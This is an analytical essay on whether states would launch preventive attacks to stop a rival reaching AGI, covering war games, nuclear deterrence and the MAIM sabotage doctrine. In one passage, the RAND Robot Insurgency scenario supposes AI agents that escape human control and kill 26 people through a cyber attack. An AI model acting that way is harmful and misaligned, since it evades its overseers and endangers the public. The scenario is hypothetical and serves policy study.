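A state that disarmed a rival might still be unable to control it. Winter-Levy mentions Vietnam and the Taliban, who outlasted a far more advanced opponent, and Weisiger adds that the United States did not fail in Afghanistan and Iraq for lack of military power. These precedents would be weaker evidence if AI could do the surveillance, policing and administration that occupying armies have done badly, but nobody has shown that AI could make a hostile population accept foreign rule.

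### When retaliation weakens but survives

A state that could destroy 90 percent of a rival's nuclear arsenal would still face terrible losses from the remaining weapons. Winter-Levy describes two views on whether such a partial advantage matters. Most academic theorists think a first strike is senseless unless it destroys nearly every weapon. American policy has long also aimed to limit damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Leaders who took this second view might be bolder in a crisis if they had a partial advantage, even if they would never plan an attack in peacetime.

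The weaker side could react before that crisis. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. The obvious remedy is a larger arsenal. Suppose a government wants ten weapons, on average, to survive a first strike. It needs 50 if each has a 20 percent chance of surviving, but 500 if better surveillance cuts that chance to 2 percent. Its rival will see the 450 new weapons and may not believe they are only for retaliation.

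Other remedies are quicker but more dangerous. A government could prepare to launch as soon as its sensors detected an attack, which would protect its silo missiles but leave only minutes to discover a false alarm. It could also delegate or automate the decision to launch, as many vulnerable teams did in the cyber experiment. Even small changes add risk, since launchers that drive faster have more accidents and submarines that communicate less are harder to recall after a mistake.

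A state might adopt these measures in response to an AI capability that doesn't exist, as Mueller's point about beliefs implies. The measures could also make a real capability harder to use. If the state leading in AI had found 95 percent of a rival's weapons, it might see the rest go on high alert. It would then have less chance of disarming the rival and more reason to fear an accidental war.

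## Exercises about AGI races: what players did when they feared a rival's lead

Several groups have run exercises in which players respond to a rival that may soon build AGI. These offer some evidence of what a government might do if it believed AGI would give a decisive advantage. In a RAND exercise, Americans who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. In the game Intelligence Rising, the side losing the race often used military force to stop the side that was ahead.

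The AGI exercises mostly led to spying, cyber attacks and unspecified military action. Cold War players rarely used nuclear weapons but often went to war, so the difference in caution between the two groups may be smaller than it seems. The AGI exercises also differed from the older games in who played, how long they played and whether anyone could retaliate.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

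RAND, whose staff built some of the first crisis games in the 1950s, now runs a series of exercises about AGI. Ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They hear about an emergency set 12 to 18 months in the future, question an expert, discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a policy. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they respond again. The exercise takes two hours, and the players need no preparation.

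In the published exercises about China, everyone plays on the American side. China appears only in the briefings, and RAND writes both turns in advance, so no Chinese team can retaliate if the players recommend something reckless.

RAND runs the exercises to learn what information, capabilities and plans a government would need, rather than to predict what it would do. Notetakers listen for these needs, and analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

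Around October 2025, when the first report was published, Girven of the RAND team counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Many have little to do with a rival's lead. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about lost jobs and economic disruption.

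### Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario deals with the fear of falling behind. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for help.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, summarise six runs of the scenario. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage advocated a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's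 advantage to reach an understanding with China.

A more aggressive response doesn't have to be an attack. Participants often recommended investing more and relaxing energy regulations, and looked for ways to give AI companies secret government data. None of these would give China much reason to retaliate militarily. But participants also discussed options that could help American AI development while making a crisis with China more dangerous. How seriously they took those options depended on what they thought a first-mover advantage would be and lead to. This is the best sign in RAND's exercises that expecting such an advantage can make people more willing to risk a conflict.

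It is weaker evidence that expecting China to exploit AGI makes people more willing to confront China, because participants formed their own views about AGI. Someone who already distrusted China might expect it to exploit AGI and also favour confronting it. Persuading that person that second place was safe might change very little. Someone who already wanted a confrontation might also find the case for a first-mover advantage unusually convincing.

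A first-mover advantage is also much weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. The first company to sell a product may earn more than its competitors for years without being able to dictate to them. Some participants may have meant permanent dominance, while others may only have meant that the leader would be richer and better armed for a while. The participants wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the advantage would last.

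The players also had to decide whether to believe the claims about AI. The Chinese programme was still a goal with a deadline, and the American company had a reason to exaggerate because it was asking for support. General Kenney had a similar problem with his estimate of the Soviet arsenal in 1950.

By the second turn, the United States may already be ahead, which would give China the stronger motive to attack. The exercise can't show whether China would do so, because nobody plays China. The American players first fear losing the race and are then tempted to press their lead, but they never have to decide what to do in the last months before a rival pulls away.

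### Whom the players blamed

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, the players' response depended on who they thought had attacked them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025. In the game, a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and in the first turn nobody knows who is responsible.

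Players said that if China was responsible for the incident, it was an act of war, and the United States would have to respond assertively and act before China could move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players might want China in an international coalition. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they would need China's help at once to stop it from spreading. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

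In the second turn, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. A government that had blamed China a week earlier would have been preparing to confront a nuclear power over an attack China hadn't carried out, and would have antagonised the country whose help it most needed.

These players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. A state that secretly sabotages a rival's AI project may hope that the rival won't know whom to blame, but the rival might still hit back hard, possibly at the wrong country. The earlier worked example gave a covert cyber attack a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, which looks too low if the attack kills people. An attack that only ruined a few weeks of computing might provoke much less anger.

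Smith and colleagues list seven issues that the players' decisions depended on. Nuclear retaliation is not among them, although players were considering a confrontation with China. Some players may have taken the danger for granted or mentioned it only briefly. The notetakers were listening for gaps in knowledge and preparation, so they could easily have left out a brief remark.

The exercise reports do seem to mention deterrence when players discuss it at length. It was a key issue in RAND's ten exercises on biological weapons, which involved 119 people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) says players had to judge where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence might lie once several states and other groups were racing to acquire AI-designed viruses. This makes the absence of nuclear retaliation from the Robot Insurgency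 list slightly more meaningful, but it doesn't come close to showing that players had forgotten about China's arsenal.

The 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs were also a mixed group, with 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts at RAND or elsewhere. Only the fourth group was all officials. The scenario changed slightly between runs, so it would be hard to tell whether the officials were more cautious than the analysts.

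### Intelligence Rising

Players of Intelligence Rising face live opponents. Two teams play states, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Google or Baidu. Each turn, a team decides how to divide its AI research and chooses up to two other actions, which can be anything from a new law to an invasion. It can keep these other actions secret. Teams commit to their decisions without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator then decides what happens. The research leads towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

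*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Spying and cyber attacks were widespread, and teams very often stole each other's AI models or the secrets of how to build them. American companies usually sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Races often ended with the losing bloc taking military action to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Teams sometimes used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan.

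In these exercises, the attacks by losing blocs come closest to a preventive attack by a laggard. They fit half of the theory behind MAIM, since the losing teams did try to stop their rivals. But the prospect of sabotage is also supposed to restrain the leader, and it evidently did not do so in the games that ended in fighting.

Theft can be a substitute for an attack, because a team that can copy its rival's AI has less reason to destroy it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to superintelligence, makes this point about real states, arguing that America's adversaries might keep pace with an American project by stealing its results. If so, security measures meant to protect a lead could make an attack more tempting, since they would block the laggard's safer way of catching up. The paper adds that such security would probably require extreme centralisation, which could leave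 the project more exposed to a single strike.

*The Manhattan Trap* also cites a war game in which the runners-up in a race to superintelligence regularly enter direct military conflict. The game is probably Intelligence Rising, so this result should not count as a separate finding.

Winning was often less decisive than the losing side might have feared, because several teams frequently reached radically transformative AI at the same time and no single team dominated. In some games, players may therefore have gone to war to prevent a monopoly that would not have happened anyway. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how often a team attacked a rival that was about to win alone.

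Teams did reach agreements, but with difficulty. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, for example by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Even after agreeing to slow down and concentrate on safety, teams struggled to trust each other and often cheated. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between rivals. The facilitators came to believe that success depended on an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such a guarantee would address what a laggard fears most, but it would face the commitment problem that Patell and Guest describe.

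### How far the rules explain the fighting

A losing team in Intelligence Rising may have had much less reason to avoid war than a losing government would. The online version of the game, which produced these results, has victory conditions for each team and conditions under which everyone loses. A player who cares only about winning and is certain to be defeated loses nothing by starting a war that ruins everyone. A real government that came second would still have a country to protect. If players also expected the game to end once somebody deployed the most advanced AI, they could attack at that point without facing the consequences.

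The game also measures military strength as a single abstract resource called hard power. This represents mutual vulnerability poorly, since North Korea would score very low despite its nuclear deterrent. The facilitator could correct for this by ruling that an attack on a nuclear state brought devastating retaliation, but then the lesson would depend on the facilitator's views about deterrence.

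Gruetzemacher and colleagues are candid about this problem. The three people who facilitated the games had also helped design Intelligence Rising, and they acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions. Each led between 15 and 20 of the 43 games, so none saw even half of them. They filled in a form recording what had happened for only 17 games, and wrote a report for the client for about a quarter. Later, each facilitator listed the patterns they remembered, and the three sorted the lists into groups together.

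Their paper is therefore good evidence that losing teams attacked in more than a few games, but it gives no reliable rate, because "often" could mean a third of the games or most of them. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) went further and reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The project can't validate that alarm, because its designers already shared it and built the game partly to spread it.

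The players were not typical of governments either. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on the dangers of AI. Of the other 38 groups, 13 were student groups or university courses, and most of the rest came from think tanks, training programmes, companies and academia. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with some expertise in AI, which is different from experience of military crises. If officials are still more cautious than students, as they were in the games of the 1960s, they might fight less often in Intelligence Rising.

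Few of the players can have known how Chinese leaders think. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. The facilitators found that even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. The facilitators' impression that China was more consistent and rational than the United States in reducing risk may mainly reflect how Western players imagine the Chinese government.

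### A chip embargo and an "optimal" China

A race can also become dangerous without sabotage. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in which the American team blocked all exports of computer chips to China. The moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan has the most advanced chip factories. Both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring them unimaginable power, and each feared what the other might do with it.

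The American team may have seen its embargo as cautious compared with an attack. But if the embargo convinced China that it would lose the race, it could give China the motive for war that the theory of commitment problems describes. The game is weak evidence that this would happen, since the moderator decided that an invasion had become more likely.

In most of these exercises, players decided for themselves how much an AI lead would matter. Some scenarios in the AI Futures tabletop exercise instead set a government's beliefs in advance. In one, the American government is unusually worried about AI and unusually competent, and it leads an international agreement to pause development. In another, "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the worried and competent one, and it considers both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable.

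Scenarios like these could show how a laggard might behave if it was determined to prevent a rival's dominance. But comparing the two would not isolate the effect of believing that such dominance is unacceptable, because they also differ in which government is competent and how much it fears losing control of AI. A player who has agreed to treat dominance as unacceptable also might not feel what a government facing it would feel.

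### Comparing AGI exercises with the Cold War games

| | Cold War crisis games, 1958–72 | RAND's Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Mainly officials, officers and academics | Officials and analysts | Mainly students, researchers and people working on AI |
| Live opponent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who decided how the enemy responded | The enemy team and the umpires | Scenario writers, in advance | The other teams and the facilitator |
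| Typical length | Several days | Two hours | Four to five hours |
| Main record | Written moves and transcripts of discussions | Notetakers' summaries | Facilitators' forms and memories |

Pauly measured restraint mainly by whether players used nuclear weapons. The AGI players may have been just as restrained by that measure, since none of the twelve recurring patterns that Gruetzemacher and colleagues identify is about nuclear weapons. A team could still have used them, because "military actions" could include a nuclear strike.

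The Cold War players look much less cautious if we count military force of any kind. POLEX II ended in hostilities, the teams in the Vietnam games were already at war, and the American side in the BETA game over Berlin chose to fight. If a losing team in Intelligence Rising bombed a data centre, it took a step that these players would not have ruled out. Both sets of games are compatible with the idea that people avoid nuclear war but are much more willing to start a smaller war.

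Sabotage has no close equivalent in the Cold War records, so a better comparison is the cyber experiment by Schneider and colleagues, in which most teams with a cyber weapon used it in the severe crisis. Those teams had already been invaded, whereas theft and hacking were routine in Intelligence Rising. Players in both seem to have considered a cyber attack less serious than war. But the Robot Insurgency players, who were the target of one, said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war. A saboteur and its victim could easily disagree in the same way about how serious an attack was.

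The time available may matter as much as the choice of weapons. Davison observed that advocates of bold policies became cautious once they had to play a government in RAND's game of the 1950s. Two Moonshots, a two-hour discussion with no opponent, was closer to the classrooms where those advocates had sounded bold. Some participants who wanted an aggressive response might have changed their minds if a Chinese team had spent the next three days answering it.

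They might also have become more aggressive. The players in Proud Prophet had nearly two weeks, and their simulated war destroyed much of the world. A live opponent can frighten players into restraint, but can also anger them or leave them seeing only bad options. No published Day After AGI exercise on a race with China tests which effect would be stronger.

It is even harder to tell from the AGI exercises why players held back when they did. Pauly could at least search transcripts for players' reasons. The closest equivalent in Two Moonshots is the participants' concern about "strategic and crisis stability", which might mean fear of a nuclear exchange or of something much smaller. In Intelligence Rising, a team that made an agreement may have feared its rival's arsenal, the AI itself or losing the game.

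### An experiment on the belief itself

No published exercise appears to have varied whether players believed an AGI lead would be decisive while holding everything else fixed. Two Moonshots compares people who already held different beliefs, and Intelligence Rising makes no systematic comparison. So there is no direct experimental evidence that expecting a rival's permanent dominance would make a government attack, or that assured retaliation would stop it.

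In such an experiment, every team could play the government of a nuclear-armed state whose rival was about to reach AGI. Researchers would tell half of the teams, chosen at random, that their advisers expected the leader to stay ahead permanently, and the other half that a country that fell behind would probably catch up in two years. Each team would then choose whether to wait, negotiate, steal the technology, sabotage the project or bomb it. Afterwards, researchers would ask players how likely they had thought permanent dominance was, since some might not have believed their advisers.

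The number of teams needed would depend on the size of the effect. If 20 percent of teams attacked when they expected to catch up and 60 percent attacked when they did not, researchers would need about 23 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only 40 percent attacked when they did not expect to catch up, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group. RAND has run hundreds of short exercises, so a total of 160 teams is realistic, though they would all have to play the same scenario.

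To find out whether mutual vulnerability restrains a team that fears a rival's lead, the researchers would also have to vary the chance of retaliation. They would tell some teams that the leader could certainly strike back with nuclear weapons, and others that it probably could not. If the belief in permanent dominance caused just as many attacks in both cases, the fear of retaliation would be doing little to prevent them. Testing this would take considerably more teams.

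The design could easily produce misleading results if it allowed only nuclear attacks, because almost every team might refuse, whatever it believed about AI. At least some teams would also need a live opponent, because the trailing side's decision depends on how it expects the leader to respond. CNAS has called for an exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project, which would test the American side. An equally useful exercise would put the American project in the lead and ask experts on China to play the Chinese government deciding whether to stop it.

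## Strategists' assessments: how likely preventive attack is and what might prevent it

Until somebody runs such an experiment, estimates of the likelihood of a preventive attack will depend on strategists' judgments, which differ widely. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at one extreme, because those three expect states to sabotage any rival that seeks sole dominance in AI, and put Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at RAND at the other. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider when a state might use force to secure the benefits of AGI for itself or deny them to a rival, and they think war is unlikely.

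### Four variables

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the published version of Burdette and Demelash's framework, which has four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. In the earlier worked example, effectiveness was s, and cost was C plus the risk of retaliation. The expected shift and the inevitability of conflict together determined q and D.

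The most dangerous expectation is that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. Clark stresses that much depends on how fast AI spreads through an economy and its armed forces. If a country has far better models than its rival but its military needs ten years to use them, the rival has ten years to catch up.

A preventive attack also makes sense only if it would work. If AGI requires enormous computing power, Burdette and Demelash advise building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres so that no single attack can stop the project. If AGI depended mainly on an algorithm instead, an attacker would have even fewer useful targets, because bombing a data centre wouldn't eliminate knowledge of the algorithm.

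The consequences for the attacker vary greatly with the method. Corrupting a training run might bring only a diplomatic protest, while missile strikes on American or Chinese soil could start a major war. But Mueller notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, so a government may have no option that is both safe and decisive.

A government might see intolerable demands from a stronger rival as inevitable, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. General Kenney wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1950 partly because he thought the two countries were already at war. France probably wouldn't consider attacking the United States to stop it from reaching AGI first, because it doesn't expect the two countries to fight afterwards.

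A preventive attack looks attractive only if all four variables favour it, which is one reason to expect such attacks to be rare. If the variables were independent and each had a 40 percent chance of favouring an attack, all four would do so in fewer than 3 percent of cases. But they are not fully independent. A government that expects to lose its autonomy may also decide that conflict is inevitable, and then persuade itself that an attack would work.

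### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that states appear more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

The four variables may explain this. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, against a rival that may be stronger and can still retaliate. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works and roughly what it can do. It may also have new weapons or defences that make an attack easier and retaliation less frightening.

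The American nuclear monopoly did not lead to war, probably in large part because the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. So a monopoly makes an attack more tempting only if it also protects the attacker from the retaliation it fears most. AGI might never provide that protection, if Fearon is right that states will still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after it is developed.

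Attacks by laggards could still be more common overall than attacks by states with a monopoly, because a monopoly might never arise. Suppose, for illustration, that a laggard attacked in 2 percent of races and that a state with a monopoly attacked 5 percent of the time. If only 30 percent of races produced a monopoly, attacks to preserve one would occur in about 1.5 percent of races.

### Belief and desperation

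Mueller thinks the AI race will lead to war only if AI gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then fails to stop them. He thinks deterrence is less likely to fail than much of the debate assumes, because wars between states are rare even though hostile governments have always been common. He sees no reason why deterrence should work worse in disputes about AI, unless leaders believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous.

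That exception is why Mueller emphasizes beliefs so much. He advises the country that is ahead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. But he admits that AI companies have more influence over these expectations than the American government does, and that they have an incentive to make dramatic claims to attract investment. Clark sees a related dilemma. Officials need to understand how powerful AI may become, but convincing them could make an attack more likely. Keeping them ignorant would also be dangerous, since they might then learn of a rival's breakthrough with no plans and very little time to respond.

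The likelihood of preventive attack also depends on what leaders believe AGI would let a rival do. Mueller lists powers that enthusiasts attribute to AGI, including irresistible weapons, invulnerability to nuclear attack, explosive economic growth and the ability to manipulate a rival's politics. A government that expected its rival only to grow much richer would have reason to fear decline, but much less reason to fear for its survival than one that expected its own missiles to become useless.

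Patell and Guest suggest that a government with that second fear might accept the risk of nuclear war. Burdette and Demelash, whom Clark quotes, agree that leaders "might roll the iron dice", but only under demanding conditions. Leaders would have to believe that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them. They would also have to believe that they could prevent this by force without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway.

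Mutual vulnerability can still restrain a desperate government through that last condition. The government still finds subjugation unacceptable, but a large attack looks self-defeating, so it is likely to look for a smaller one. Mueller's example of desperation is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941. Japanese leaders could at least hope that a stronger enemy would tire of a long war. A state that attacked a nuclear power would also have to hope that its enemy did not use the nuclear weapons it already had.

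### What American and Chinese leaders seem to believe

Public evidence suggests that neither government is now acting on a firm belief that AI will give one side a decisive advantage. Mazarr argues in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither side seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. He writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese officials' views, he says, describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

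*Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026) reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, though this could change. CNAS expects that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. It also recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country in second place can recover.

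Yet some American strategists take preventive attack seriously. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a think tank, has written that if China made a surprise breakthrough, the American government should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run its AGI, including strikes before China had built AGI. Officials would have to decide which sites to attack and with which weapons, and weigh what the strikes might lead to. Stokes's contingency plan is not government policy, but Chinese analysts can read it and may wonder whether American officials have similar plans.

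Data centres have become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. This is weak evidence that a government would start a war over AI, because Iran was already at war.

There is little direct evidence from Chinese sources. Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. If Chinese officials think the same way, they may see a private company's breakthrough as a military one, even if the American government had little to do with it. That is a much weaker belief than thinking the breakthrough would allow the United States to dominate China forever.

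The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, which should make permanent defeat hard to imagine at present. But China has less computing power, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. A Chinese leader who thought progress depended mainly on computing power might therefore expect the American lead to grow.

Automated research could have the same effect. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state whose AI could do all AI research might turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They assume that Chinese analysts understand this as well as American ones do. That is a sensible assumption for planning, but it isn't evidence of what China's leaders have concluded.

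Governments would also have good reason to hide any plans for sabotage. Kennedy asked about attacking China's nuclear programme through private diplomatic channels, and a historian relying on public statements in 1963 would have missed it. The available evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the belief does not yet visibly drive either government's policy. There are also some signs of cooperation. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

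### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that powerful states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whatever anyone recommends. They want to turn this temptation into a form of deterrence, in five steps:

1. A state starts a project that could give it sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The main warning sign is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement.
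2. Its rivals conclude that their survival is at risk. If the state keeps control of its AI, it could dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI itself could threaten everyone.
3. They warn the state, then sabotage the project if it continues. They might begin by secretly corrupting training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centres.
4. A state that expects this response chooses a slower project that its rivals can observe and tolerate.
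5. Governments use the time to agree on inspections and other ways to verify what each is building.

This works only if projects remain exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are, because leading AI developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. MAIM's supporters also want governments to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection as a drastic escalation.

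Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens a whole society, MAIM threatens only an AI project. A threat of nuclear retaliation can be hard to believe, but even a small chance of losing every major city is frightening. A threat of sabotage is easier to believe because sabotage removes a danger to the saboteur. But it frightens the target much less, since a country that loses a data centre can build another.

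Sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation in that it comes before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja call this "preemption", though much of it would be preventive by the usual definition, because the rival's AI might still be years from threatening anyone. They add that MAIM doesn't require the target to know who was responsible, since the prospect of losing its project to an anonymous attacker can deter a leader. But the victim of an anonymous attack may guess who did it, and the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario showed how serious a wrong guess could be.

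Their comparison with American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme now looks weaker as evidence of stability. They made it in September 2025, and a much larger war began five months later. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Objections and replies

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues Mueller and Mazarr criticised MAIM in 2025, and Mazarr repeats their main objections in a later essay. He doesn't find the threat credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a saboteur needs to disrupt only the most advanced projects, which depend on a few enormous sites and fragile supplies. This reply is convincing if the saboteur wants to delay a project by some months, but less so if the aim is a lasting halt, especially in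 the United States, where Mueller thinks the industry is already so large and diverse that it is hard to attack effectively.

Rehman and his colleagues also doubted that the threat of sabotage would make any state stop. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it. Suppose that being the only state to reach superintelligence is worth 100 and trying costs 10. If sabotage stops four attempts in five, trying is still worth 10 on average, while giving up is worth nothing.

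Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that the state has other choices. Under MAIM, rivals would threaten to sabotage projects that use especially dangerous methods, above all fully automated research, and leave safer projects alone. If a slower project is worth 40, the state in the example should choose it. This holds only if the state trusts its rivals to tolerate the slower project and sabotage is reliable. If sabotage stopped only two attempts in five, trying for sole control would be worth 50, and the state would race.

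Another difficulty is deciding when to act. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold, and he doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and states seem reluctant to test how destructive the attack would have to be.

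Everyone would notice a power cut across a continent, however, whereas automated research is arriving gradually. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. Outsiders would have to judge when humans had stopped making important contributions. Some critics fear that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years, which would give rivals time to respond, though perhaps not enough to be sure that the research was fully automated.

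Mazarr also warns that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to block the attack. Each side would therefore have reason to hurry and hide its progress, while watching the other with what he and his colleagues called "an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja say critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They expect clearer warnings and inspections to reduce those dangers.

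A frightened government that is behind in the race might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM, but putting MAIM into practice would add dangers. Governments would prepare ways into each other's data centres, and each might mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. By adopting MAIM as public doctrine, they would also be telling sceptical leaders that finishing second could be fatal, which is the belief Mueller wants to discourage.

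The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply that description to the bid for dominance and regard sabotage as self-defence. The leader in the race is unlikely to share that view while its data centres are under attack. Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM also depends on the United States preferring a negotiated slowdown to a war with China. That preference seems plausible early in a race, but a government that thought it was weeks from winning might refuse to slow down.

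### Which part of the decision to change

The alternatives to MAIM try to make a preventive attack less attractive. In the earlier example, a government that thought its rival had a 50 percent chance of gaining and using dominance would attack if the attack had a 50 percent chance of succeeding and a 10 percent chance of provoking nuclear retaliation. With the same invented losses, a large enough change in any one of these probabilities would make waiting the better choice.

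| Approach | Number it changes | Starting value | Value at which waiting becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience, as in AGI Rideout | Chance that an attack works | 50% | Below 24% |
| Credible restraint | Chance that the rival gains dominance and uses it | 50% | Below 24% |
| Threats of punishment | Chance of nuclear retaliation | 10% | Above 23% |

MAIM instead keeps attacks likely to succeed, which is meant to make the leader slow down. If the leader slows down, the chance of dominance falls and nobody needs to attack. Otherwise, rivals face a growing threat from a leader that is still exposed to attack.

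Mueller sees problems with relying on the threat of punishment to deter attacks. An attacker would know that a massive missile strike on American data centres would risk nuclear war. But some attacks are too small or ambiguous for a nuclear response, and nobody can say in advance exactly which. A state losing the race might also be willing to accept damage to its own AI projects in exchange for damaging the leader's. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse, and that threat might be harder to believe.

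### AGI Rideout

Resilience reduces the need for such threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The proposal draws on the changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It is meant to keep the United States safe whoever gets AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

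The strategy could reduce the risk of attack by either country, even if only the United States adopted it. Protecting American data centres lowers the chance that a Chinese attack would succeed. Being able to counter Chinese AI weapons would make American leaders less afraid of coming second, so they would have less reason to attack China.

Resilience works least well against sabotage when the attacker expects to lose little by trying it. The covert cyber attack in the earlier example had a 20 percent chance of success and an expected loss to the attacker of only 15. If better security halved the chance of success, a government that sees a 50 percent chance of its rival's dominance would still expect the attack to prevent an expected loss of 50. Security would have to cut the chance of success below 3 percent before waiting became better. Mueller also argues, without using numbers, that an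 attacker who would lose almost nothing by trying has little reason not to.

Resilience is also expensive because companies would have to duplicate facilities, and the added security measures would slow their work. Mueller expects companies to resist if they don't see the need, and an attacker can look for whatever they leave unprotected. A state that is behind and sees its rival hardening data centres may attack before the work is finished, just as a declining state may fight before its rival becomes stronger. Making a project impossible to stop also won't reassure governments that fear what it will produce.

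### Credible restraint

Patell and Guest address that fear. To protect the United States from a preventive attack, they want it to show that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for threatening another country's survival, even if AI made this easy. They claim only that this strategy deserves comparison with the others, not that it is the best. They note that Washington sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning a war.

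Patell and Guest name the two weaknesses of such promises described earlier. The power shift problem is that AI could make the United States too strong to care about the penalties for breaking its word. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown a hundredfold. The type shift problem is that US leaders or their aims could change, especially once dominance was within reach.

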